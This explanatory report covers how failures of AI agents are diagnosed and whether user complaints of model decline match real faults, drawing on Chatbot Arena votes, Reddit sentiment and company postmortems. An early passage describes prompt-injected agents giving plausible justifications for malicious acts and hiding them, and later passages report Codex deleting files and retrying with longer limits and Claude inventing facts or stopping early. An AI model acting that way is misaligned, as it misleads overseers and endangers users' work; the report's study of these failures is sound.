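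Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100 percent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. A set of 55 natural failures from another benchmark, AFTraj, is a better guide to ordinary debugging. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty step in 54.5 percent of those failures.

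People who read logs can also mistake what is common for what is harmful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9 percent of the successful ones had arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6 percent of the test cases delivered their attacks that way, so the figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and target behaviour, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files. They therefore argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should change that history and run the agent again, or use a method that has been checked against such experiments.

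### Whether the agent's own explanation counts

If you ask the agent why it forwarded the contract, its answer is new text that the model generates from the context, including its record of what it did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations. Models don't have access to the internal processes that produced their output. Asking for an explanation along with a decision can change the decision. The explanations also tend to match what the user seems to want to hear, and sometimes contain invented details.

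Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because the attacker's text may still be in the context when the agent explains itself. He and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can produce a reasonable-sounding justification for a malicious act. An attacker can also instruct the agent to hide what it did, as many attacks in Gray Swan's competition required.

Experiments can measure how reliable a model's explanations of its decisions are. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a piece of text into a prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the text. A faithful explanation mentions the text only if it changed the decision, so the paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between changes and mentions over many cases. Suppose the inserted text changes 40 of 100 decisions, and the model mentions it in 30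 of those 40 cases and in 10 of the other 60. The correlation is then 0.58. A model that mentioned the text every time would never miss a real cause, but its explanations would be useless for distinguishing text that changed the decision from text that didn't.

A model's explanation of its own action can still be a good guide to which pieces of context to test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such explanations help predict how a model will behave. If the assistant says it was following a company policy, the operator can search the context for that policy, remove it and replay the case. The replays test whether the policy caused the action, so the explanation doesn't have to be accurate to be useful.

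With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the internal activity, but a signal they can read there doesn't necessarily cause the agent's behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could detect from a model's internal state whether it was treating text as an instruction or as data. To test whether this signal affected behaviour, they altered the internal state and observed what the agent did next. Alterations at the injected text or just before the action made attacks less successful, while the same alterations at random positions had little effect.

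## Are users right when they say a model has got worse?

Most people who suspect that a model has got worse have no logs to replay, so they compare today's answers with what they remember or expect. Expectations can rise while the model stays the same. In a large set of blind votes on unchanged models, people rejected both answers more often as the months passed. But waves of complaints have coincided with faults that companies admitted. Even users who correctly notice a decline can misidentify its cause.

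### A million votes on unchanged models

The best evidence on rising standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. They left out 23 model names, such as `gemini-pro`, because the model behind each could have changed.

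They describe a vote with two quantities. Each answer has a quality, $q_a$ or $q_b$, as the voter perceives it, and the voter has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

$$\text{“both are bad”} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose a voter would rate the two answers 6 and 5 out of 10. With a threshold of 5.5, the voter picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both, but still thinks the first is better. A rising standard should therefore produce more rejections without changing which model people prefer.

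To measure this, Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself at other times:

$$\text{BothBad}_{i} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{i}$$

Here $\text{BothBad}_i$ is 1 if vote $i$ rejected both answers and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_p$ is the usual rejection rate for pair $p$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random remainder. The slope $\beta$ is the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same two models.

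| Votes on unchanged pairs | Average share | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes that pick a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes fell by up to 9.4 percentage points in the first months, when the site had few voters and few models. It later partly recovered. The claim that only the standard changed is therefore safest for 2024, which supplied 92 percent of the votes.

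Most pairs have votes from only a few months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the rejection rate rose for all of them. On average, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent in a little over five months, or about 1.5 percentage points a month.

The models on the site improved a great deal during this time. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors were about as dissatisfied as before, rejecting both answers in 19.4 percent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last.

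### Was it really the voters?

More rejections could also come from harder prompts, changes in how the site ran the models, a redesigned page or different voters. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by measuring the trend again in votes where that explanation should matter less.

| Votes compared | Rise in “both are bad” per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
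| After adjusting for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 points |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 points |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 points |
| Models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 points |
| Within periods when the voting page's code didn't change | 1.03 points |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 points |
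| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The rows on voters show that people who came back became harsher, and that newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The change therefore can't be explained only by sceptics replacing easily pleased early users. (The site identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.) Seeing a strong model in the previous round didn't make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

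The evidence against harder prompts as the explanation is weaker. The public log doesn't contain the prompts, only labels such as "complexity" that a language model assigned afterwards, so nobody could check how people judged the same question a year apart. These labels and the length of the conversation together explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That figure assumes a perfect description of the prompts would explain little more than the labels do. If a perfect description could explain 10 percent of the variation, the figure falls to 2.7.

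The check on serving also leaves some doubt. A changed system prompt or output limit would often alter the length of a model's answers, so Chen and colleagues looked for models whose answers stayed about as long as before. They found only eight among the 40 they checked. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights were public and fixed, grew by 5.9 percent a month, even after adjusting for prompt length. Either the site had changed how it ran some of these models, or people were asking for different things. But the rejection rate also rose for the eight steady models, about two-thirds as much as for the whole set, so such changes can explain at most part of the trend.

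A voter can also become harder to please, either by expecting better answers or by reading more carefully and noticing flaws that were always there. Someone investigating a complaint can't tell these apart from the votes, but the difference matters because a more careful reader may have found a real fault that isn't new.

### Correcting for a rising standard

If everyone's standard rises together, models known not to have changed can show by how much. This is the idea of a frozen reference, which earlier served to catch changes in an automatic grader. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the shares of an agent's answers that people reject in two periods, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the shares they reject from the frozen reference. The corrected change is:

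$$(S_2 - S_1) - (R_2 - R_1)$$

Suppose customers reject 20 percent of a support agent's answers in March and 26 percent in June. If their rejection rate for a frozen model's answers rises from 30 to 35 percent over the same period, only 1 point of the agent's 6-point increase is specific to the agent. Subtracting the frozen model's increase adds noise, because both of its rejection rates are estimates.

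Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most votes. Before the correction, 17 of them had a significantly rising rejection rate, so a company tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

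This shows that the drift was shared, but not that it came from the voters, since harder prompts would also have hurt every model at once. The correction would have removed that effect too, so an operator can use it without knowing which of the two happened. Chen and colleagues suggest saved pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because these hold the task fixed as well.

Asking people which of two answers is better, instead of whether one answer is good enough, also helps. A user who has kept last month's answers could run the same prompts again and have a colleague pick the better answer in each pair without knowing which is older.

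### From Arena votes to agents in 2026

The size of the drift doesn't apply to agents. About 86 percent of the votes followed a single exchange, and the models weren't carrying out long jobs with tools. Someone using a coding agent can often see whether the program runs, so a shifting standard has less effect on their judgement. But rising expectations can still affect how people judge an agent's plans or the tidiness of its code. They can also lead people to give the agent harder jobs and then notice that it fails more often.

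Arena's voters were also unusual in that they had chosen to compare models, paid nothing and didn't know which model they were judging. A subscriber knows the model's name, may have read other users' complaints and may have come to depend on a particular style. These differences could make the effect larger or smaller than in the blind votes.

The records end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards were still rising in 2026. The rejection rate can't keep rising by about 20 points a year for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent.

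### The "winter break" of December 2023

While those votes were coming in, ChatGPT users began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave them outlines when they wanted finished code, or told them to fill in the rest themselves. In early December 2023, OpenAI replied on X that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th". It added that the behaviour wasn't intentional and it was looking into a fix.

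Some users then suggested that the date was the cause. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, and the model might have learned from human writing that people put off work in December. If so, the date in its context could have changed its behaviour without any change to its weights.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference far too large to be chance if the runs were independent. But the researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the comparison with a smaller sample and found no significant difference.

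The failed repetition doesn't settle the matter, because a small test can easily miss such a difference. Lynch's figures imply that detecting it four times out of five takes about 140 answers for each date. But his own result came from a single task, so it doesn't show that December shortens answers in general. Even if it did, a 5 percent drop in length wouldn't do much to explain why an assistant won't finish the work.

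In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was intended to reduce "laziness". It had evidently accepted that the behaviour was real, though not that the time of year caused it. Users may still have been wrong about when the laziness began. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, so anyone who compared later answers with October's was probably comparing two different models.

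### Complaints around new releases

Reddit posts provide a longer record of complaints. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI systems, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to label each post's attitude to the AI it mentioned as positive, neutral or negative, and these labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 150 posts. They also sorted the posts by theme, such as "performance decline perception".

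The researchers compared posts from equal periods before and after each of 35 releases. The periods ran from 25 to 131 days, depending on the company. The table shows the changes around six of the releases.

| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 points | +1.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 points | −4.3 points |
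| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 points | +6.4 points |
| Claude 4.5 | +4.0 points | −7.7 points |

User reactions to OpenAI's releases followed something like a cycle. After GPT-4o, the largest increase was in posts about the gap between the promised features and those people could use. There was a backlash when ChatGPT replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users mourned the older model's personality, and others reported broken writing and coding routines. The anger subsided with GPT-5.1, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery without much enthusiasm. Reactions to other companies' releases followed different patterns, so the cycle isn't a general rule.

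Slowly rising standards can't explain the reaction to GPT-5. The negative share of posts about OpenAI grew by about 0.12 percentage points a week over the whole period. That trend would add less than 1 point between the two 46-day periods, but the actual increase was 10. Users were also right that the model had changed, since OpenAI had announced it. Whether the new model was worse depended on what they had used the old one for.

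Users' standards can't be the only influence on the long-term trends either. The negative share of Reddit posts about Anthropic fell from 49 to 27 percent between late 2023 and late 2025, while it rose for OpenAI and Google. These posts reflect general attitudes, including anger about prices and usage limits, so they can't be compared directly with judgements of single answers.

### The Opus 4.1 bug

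The release of Claude 4.1 in August 2025 comes closest to a test of whether complaints follow real faults, because Anthropic acknowledged that a bug had degraded Opus 4.1 from August 28 to 31. The share of posts about declining performance was 6.8 percentage points higher in the 55 days after the release than in the 55 days before it, the largest increase of any theme.

The timing fits, but the bug officially lasted four days and the comparison covers almost four months. Weekly usage limits also took effect during the later period, and many of the posts were about them. One user predicted when the model was released that Anthropic would quietly make it worse within weeks, and advised others to save evidence. Someone who expected that could easily read a few bad answers as proof.

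After Anthropic marked the bug as fixed, some users insisted that the model was still worse. It's impossible to tell from their posts whether they were right. The official notice doesn't prove them wrong, since companies have sometimes found further faults when they looked again.

The bug also affects the comparison for the next release, because the 55 days after Claude 4.1 serve as the "before" period for Claude 4.5. Some of the newer model's improvement in the table may be due to the bug ending rather than to the model itself.

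Some users who complained about Gemini 2.5 were right that the model had changed, but their complaints don't show whether the new version was worse. Google replaced the version behind the product on May 6, 2025, and some later posts named the new version and called it worse, especially outside coding. But new features, usage limits and other product changes arrived during the same weeks, and nobody in these discussions compared the old and new versions blind on the same tasks.

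Sentiment changed significantly around 17 of the 35 releases, but this result also needs caution because the tests treated every post as independent. In practice, the same people post repeatedly and one angry thread prompts others. On Chatbot Arena, allowing for events that affect a whole week's votes more than doubled the margin of error.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

A more recent wave of complaints concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). By the middle of the month, early praise had given way to complaints on Chinese and foreign forums that the model had become less intelligent. A post on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), described users who believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Chinese-language users seemed to be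 the worst affected. The post suggested a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible reasons, but gave no evidence for either.

According to 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), the head of OpenAI's Codex product said on September 12 that his team had worked with some of the users who complained and had found and fixed several defects. Three days later, OpenAI released a new version of its app. Some users said it helped but didn't end the problem.

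The admission makes it likely that many of these users had noticed something real. It doesn't confirm that OpenAI was routing them to weaker models, since a product defect can make the right model give bad answers. Gradually rising standards are unlikely to explain a change of mood in under two weeks, although disappointment after an exciting launch could set in faster.

Users tried to check the routing. Some asked Astra for its knowledge cutoff or had it draw a cormorant on a bicycle. Others gave it three random challenges from a web page, then pasted the answers back so the page could try to identify the model. 凤凰网 considered the page more reliable than the older tricks, because each model has its own pattern when generating "random" numbers.

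The principle is sound, but Miao and colleagues found in their audits of resellers that a different context can make even the right model fail. The ChatGPT app's instructions or stored memories could therefore explain an unusual result on three challenges. A single drawing is even weaker evidence, because the next attempt may look quite different.

### Naming the cause

Users can be right about a decline but wrong about its cause, as happened with Claude in spring 2026. VentureBeat reported that developers accused Anthropic of degrading Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, either on purpose or because it was short of computing power. Some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. The decline was real, but Anthropic traced it to changes in its products, not in the model's weights.

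Research on blame is only indirect evidence of whether users can tell a changed model from a random bad answer, because it measures how wrong people think an act was and whom they blame for it. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people without special expertise and showed them invented conversations in which an AI insulted, deceived or disobeyed somebody. Earlier work she reviews found that people generally blame an AI more than a human for a similar act, and that they may also blame its developer when the harm seems intentional. People can even read a missing response as a refusal. These habits could make a deliberate downgrade seem more plausible to users than a bug or bad luck.

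Votes on Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of how hard it would be for one user to tell whether a model has got worse. People who saw two answers side by side chose the stronger model's answer two times out of three. At that rate, one person would need about 70 such choices to show reliably that one model is better than the other. A user who suspects a silent update has to compare new answers with remembered ones, and the two versions may be more alike than the models on Arena were.

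None of these studies measures what share of complaints matches a real change. Suppose a product has a fault in 5 percent of weeks, and complaints surge in 60 percent of those weeks. If complaints also surge in 10 percent of the weeks without a fault, 24 percent of surges happen in a week with a fault. If they surge in 2 percent of the weeks without a fault, the figure is 61 percent. To replace these invented rates with real ones, researchers would need a company's full record of changes and faults, including those that nobody complained about. A company could also switch a random group of users to another model, without telling users which group they are in, and count the complaints from both groups.

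## What did companies find when they investigated complaints?

Providers can search logs that their users can't. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated three waves of complaints about their models and published what they found. Each time they found real faults, and none of the causes they named was an unannounced change to a model's weights. This evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

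### Claude's servers, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs, all in the serving stack.

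The first began on August 5, when Anthropic started sending some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of requests were misrouted. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

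The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its TPUs, a type of AI chip made by Google. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. A question in English could get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had the fault until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. (The study of Reddit posts by Rahimzadeh and colleagues dates the Opus 4.1 fault to August 28 to 31, which doesn't match.)

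The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. Claude chooses each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. It added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

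The refund agent in Hydari and Iqbal's example normally looks up the order 64 percent of the time. If the token for that option, the most likely one, is missing from the shortlist, the agent escalates the case 56 percent of the time, asks a question 39 percent of the time and denies the refund 5 percent of the time. It never looks up the order at that step, even though the weights and the context are unchanged.

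The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To a user this would look like sampling noise, but the serving software had changed the output probabilities. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

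### Why users contradicted each other

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages in an hour when 16 percent of messages go to the wrong servers. If the system chose a server afresh for every message, 97 percent of people would reach a wrong server at least once, and the average person would reach one about three times. If the system instead kept each person on the server that received their first message, 160 people would have all 20 messages misrouted and 840 would have none.

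The real system was somewhere between these extremes. Two colleagues using the same model could give opposite reports about the same afternoon, and both could be right. Someone who retried a failed request in the same conversation would probably fail again, then find that a new conversation worked. Planted text in the conversation history produces the same pattern, so this user could easily have blamed the context.

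Anthropic's tests were unlikely to detect the first bug while it affected few requests. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of its tests and every misrouted run fails. If 0.8 percent of runs are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 69.4 percent, and detecting that reliably takes about 105,000 runs in each of the two groups being compared. If 16 percent are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 58.8 percent and about 280 runs per group are enough, but the runs have to go through the production routing during the hour when misrouting is that high. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

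Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, and notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they don't show up in tests of the final result. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's routing change.

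Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4 and finished extending it to its own platforms and Google's cloud on September 16, six weeks after the bug began. Amazon's cloud did not yet have the fix when the account came out.

### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew around September 15, 2025, when the company launched the GPT-5-Codex model. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics. It still gave a group of engineers a week to think of possible causes and test them one by one. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found several small faults and some changes in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

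OpenAI first made its own setup more like its customers'. All employees switched to the public configuration, and engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the machine that had handled the request. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Two of the faults were in the serving stack. Some older hardware did slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI stopped using it. The other fault was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the model can choose so that its output has the right format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model normally handled, and could make the agent change language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI estimates that this affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

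Compaction was a context problem. A growing share of sessions used it, and in tests the agent did worse with each additional compaction in a session. Part of the reason was that Codex was making summaries of summaries. OpenAI changed this and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

When the agent failed to edit a file, it also sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could lose the user's work if the agent was interrupted. When a task ran out of time, the agent sometimes tried again with a longer limit. Tibo doesn't show that either behaviour had become more common, so they explain the complaints better than they explain a decline.

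Customers had also changed their own setups. They were connecting more tools through MCP, a standard way of linking an agent to outside software, though their sessions weren't getting longer. Tool descriptions take up space in the context, so someone who kept adding tools could have made the agent perform worse even if the agent itself hadn't changed. Based on its tests, OpenAI recommends a minimal setup, but it doesn't publish how much extra tools reduce accuracy.

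Engineers spent much of the investigation ruling out possible causes. They compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found only two extra line breaks near the tool descriptions, which they judged harmless. They also tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes and the effect of web search, and found no regression. However, every version they tested from 0.43 onwards contained a fault that an outside developer later identified in January.

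### The fault that OpenAI's search missed

johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces this fault to a security measure that OpenAI merged on September 30, 2025, and released the next day in version 0.43. Before the main program started, it deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the computer they run on. The deleted ones included `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, which tells programs where to find shared libraries.

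The user's terminal still showed the correct setting, but any program that Codex started no longer received it. Some of these programs then failed to find fast mathematical libraries and silently used slow ones, or did work on the processor that should have run on a graphics chip. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation that normally took 0.24 seconds took 2.71. He says some graphics-chip work ran 100 to 300 times slower, but doesn't give the measurements behind that range.

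OpenAI's records support the main claim. In its release notes for version 0.80, OpenAI wrote that the missing variables were "causing 10x+ performance regressions" and thanked johnzfitch for his investigation. According to the message attached to the fix, the company had introduced the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. Johnzfitch opened his report on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged the fix the next day. He writes that he "shipped" the fix, but the release notes list it under another developer's name and credit him with the diagnosis.

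The fault can't explain the whole wave of complaints. The first complaints came about two weeks before version 0.43, and the fault affected only people with particular library setups. It slowed the agent's tools without directly changing the model's answers, so it was a change of environment. But a tool that runs ten times slower is more likely to hit a time limit, and the agent then reads the error and does something else. This could have caused some of the retries with longer limits that OpenAI's engineers had noticed, though nobody has shown that it did.

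The engineers had compared versions from before and after the change and found no difference in performance. Their test machines probably didn't depend on the deleted variables. The fault remained for another ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. A company can therefore investigate seriously and still miss a fault that doesn't occur on its own computers.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

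In spring 2026, developers complained that Claude Code ignored instructions, took unsuitable shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its explanation on April 23. It blamed a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less.

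Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium on March 4 because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box, and most users stayed on the new default. The company had expected the drop in quality but misjudged how much users would mind, and it restored the old default on April 7.

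Providers normally keep a processed copy of a conversation for a while so that they don't have to reprocess all of it for each new message. After an hour without activity, Claude Code's copy had expired, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning at that point to reduce the processing needed to resume. The software was supposed to do this once per resumed session, but from March 26 the bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

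Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it also lost its reasoning from the current turn. This explains the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. Anthropic believes the deletions also caused some customers to reach their usage limits unusually fast, because the system had to reprocess more of the conversation after each one.

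The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and trials by staff. It caused trouble only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

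Anthropic called resumed sessions a corner case. One user, Willison (2026), had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in resumed sessions than in new ones.

The instruction to write less took effect on April 16, alongside the new model Opus 4.7. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

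Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3 percent drop, and with many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared on two models. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same sentence may not cause a 3 percent drop in another product.

All three were changes to settings or context, and Anthropic found that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected. But the dates Anthropic gave leave some complaints unexplained, because none of the changes was in place before March 4, and none should have been active between April 11 and 15, except for users who hadn't installed the fix.

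### Who analysed the 6,852 session files?

Three weeks before Anthropic's explanation, a detailed complaint about Claude Code appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, the account belonged to Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip maker AMD. She wrote that her team had noticed a decline since February, and attached a statistical report that Claude had generated. Several news outlets then described the report's analysis as hers.

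*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a file shared through GitHub, contains the same figures. According to a note at the top, Claude produced the report from "my extensive data", and the text refers to the user as Ben. A user called noxa said on the discussion site Hacker News that he had written the report, and linked to a script in the same GitHub account. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's review of the episode, also divides the work this way, reporting that Laurenzo filed the complaint, Ben Vanik supplied the logs and directed the analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text.

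The report covers 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, 2026. It attributes the problem to a change Anthropic introduced between March 5 and 12, which hid Claude's reasoning from users.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
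| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These numbers contradict the report's main explanation, because hiding the reasoning can't have caused a decline that had already happened. Most of the fall in reading came before Anthropic had hidden much of the reasoning. The report also estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, when all of it was still visible.

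The size of the decline is uncertain too. The first column contains only about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the last, and in the first week alone Claude read 21.8 files per edit. During the period, benvanik went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different work could have changed these ratios without any change in Claude. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in early February, and the published figures don't separate the models, so the baseline may partly describe an older one.

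The report's count of how often Claude made excuses or stopped too early depends on how the user measured it. The script he wrote to catch this behaviour fired 173 times in 17 days, having never fired before March 8. But the script searched for phrases he had added after seeing Claude use them, and the report doesn't show that it was running before March 8.

The report also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, because the ratio between the hours of the day with the most and least reasoning rose from 2.6 before March 8 to 8.8 afterwards. But the second ratio depends on an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, it falls to about 2.6. The data are therefore weak evidence that reasoning had begun to depend on the time of day.

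### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on GitHub and, under the name bcherny, on Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. He suggested that Claude might have misread its own logs because the saved files no longer contained the hidden text.

He pointed to two other changes. On February 9, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6, letting the model decide how long to reason on each turn. In early March, it had lowered the default effort level. Users could reverse both changes in their settings. Cherny closed the complaint on GitHub.

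Hours later, he had read five transcripts from another dissatisfied user. Every request had used high effort, so the new default couldn't be the cause. He reported, again as bcherny, that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He recommended turning adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon reported more poor results with adaptive thinking off.

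Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was. Turns without reasoning may also be harder or stranger in other ways, and nobody published a replay of the same turns with reasoning forced on. Anthropic's later explanation doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the lower effort or the bug that discarded reasoning may have produced the same symptoms, or that Cherny's early hypothesis failed. But the bug didn't exist in February, so adaptive thinking and the new model are still the best candidates for the earliest part of the decline.

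The users were right that Claude Code had changed and that reasoning had something to do with it. Their logs recorded what the agent did, which was more useful than general impressions of quality. But the users had no good evidence that the hidden display was responsible or that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by load. Cherny was probably right about the display, and he correctly identified the effort setting more than two weeks before the official account. His advice to change settings was incomplete because the bug was still discarding reasoning at the time, and no effort setting would have fixed that.

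### What critics still doubt

The explanation didn't end the suspicion that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save computing power. The company denies ever degrading its models intentionally. In a statement to Nolan, it also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026). Both statements can be true. Lower effort and shorter histories save computing power as well as time, and outsiders can't tell how much each saving motivated the changes.

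Some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong or that users were using the product badly. Anthropic replied that it had announced the effort change and fully documented the causes. That doesn't answer the complaint about timing, since most of the explanation came seven weeks after the first change.

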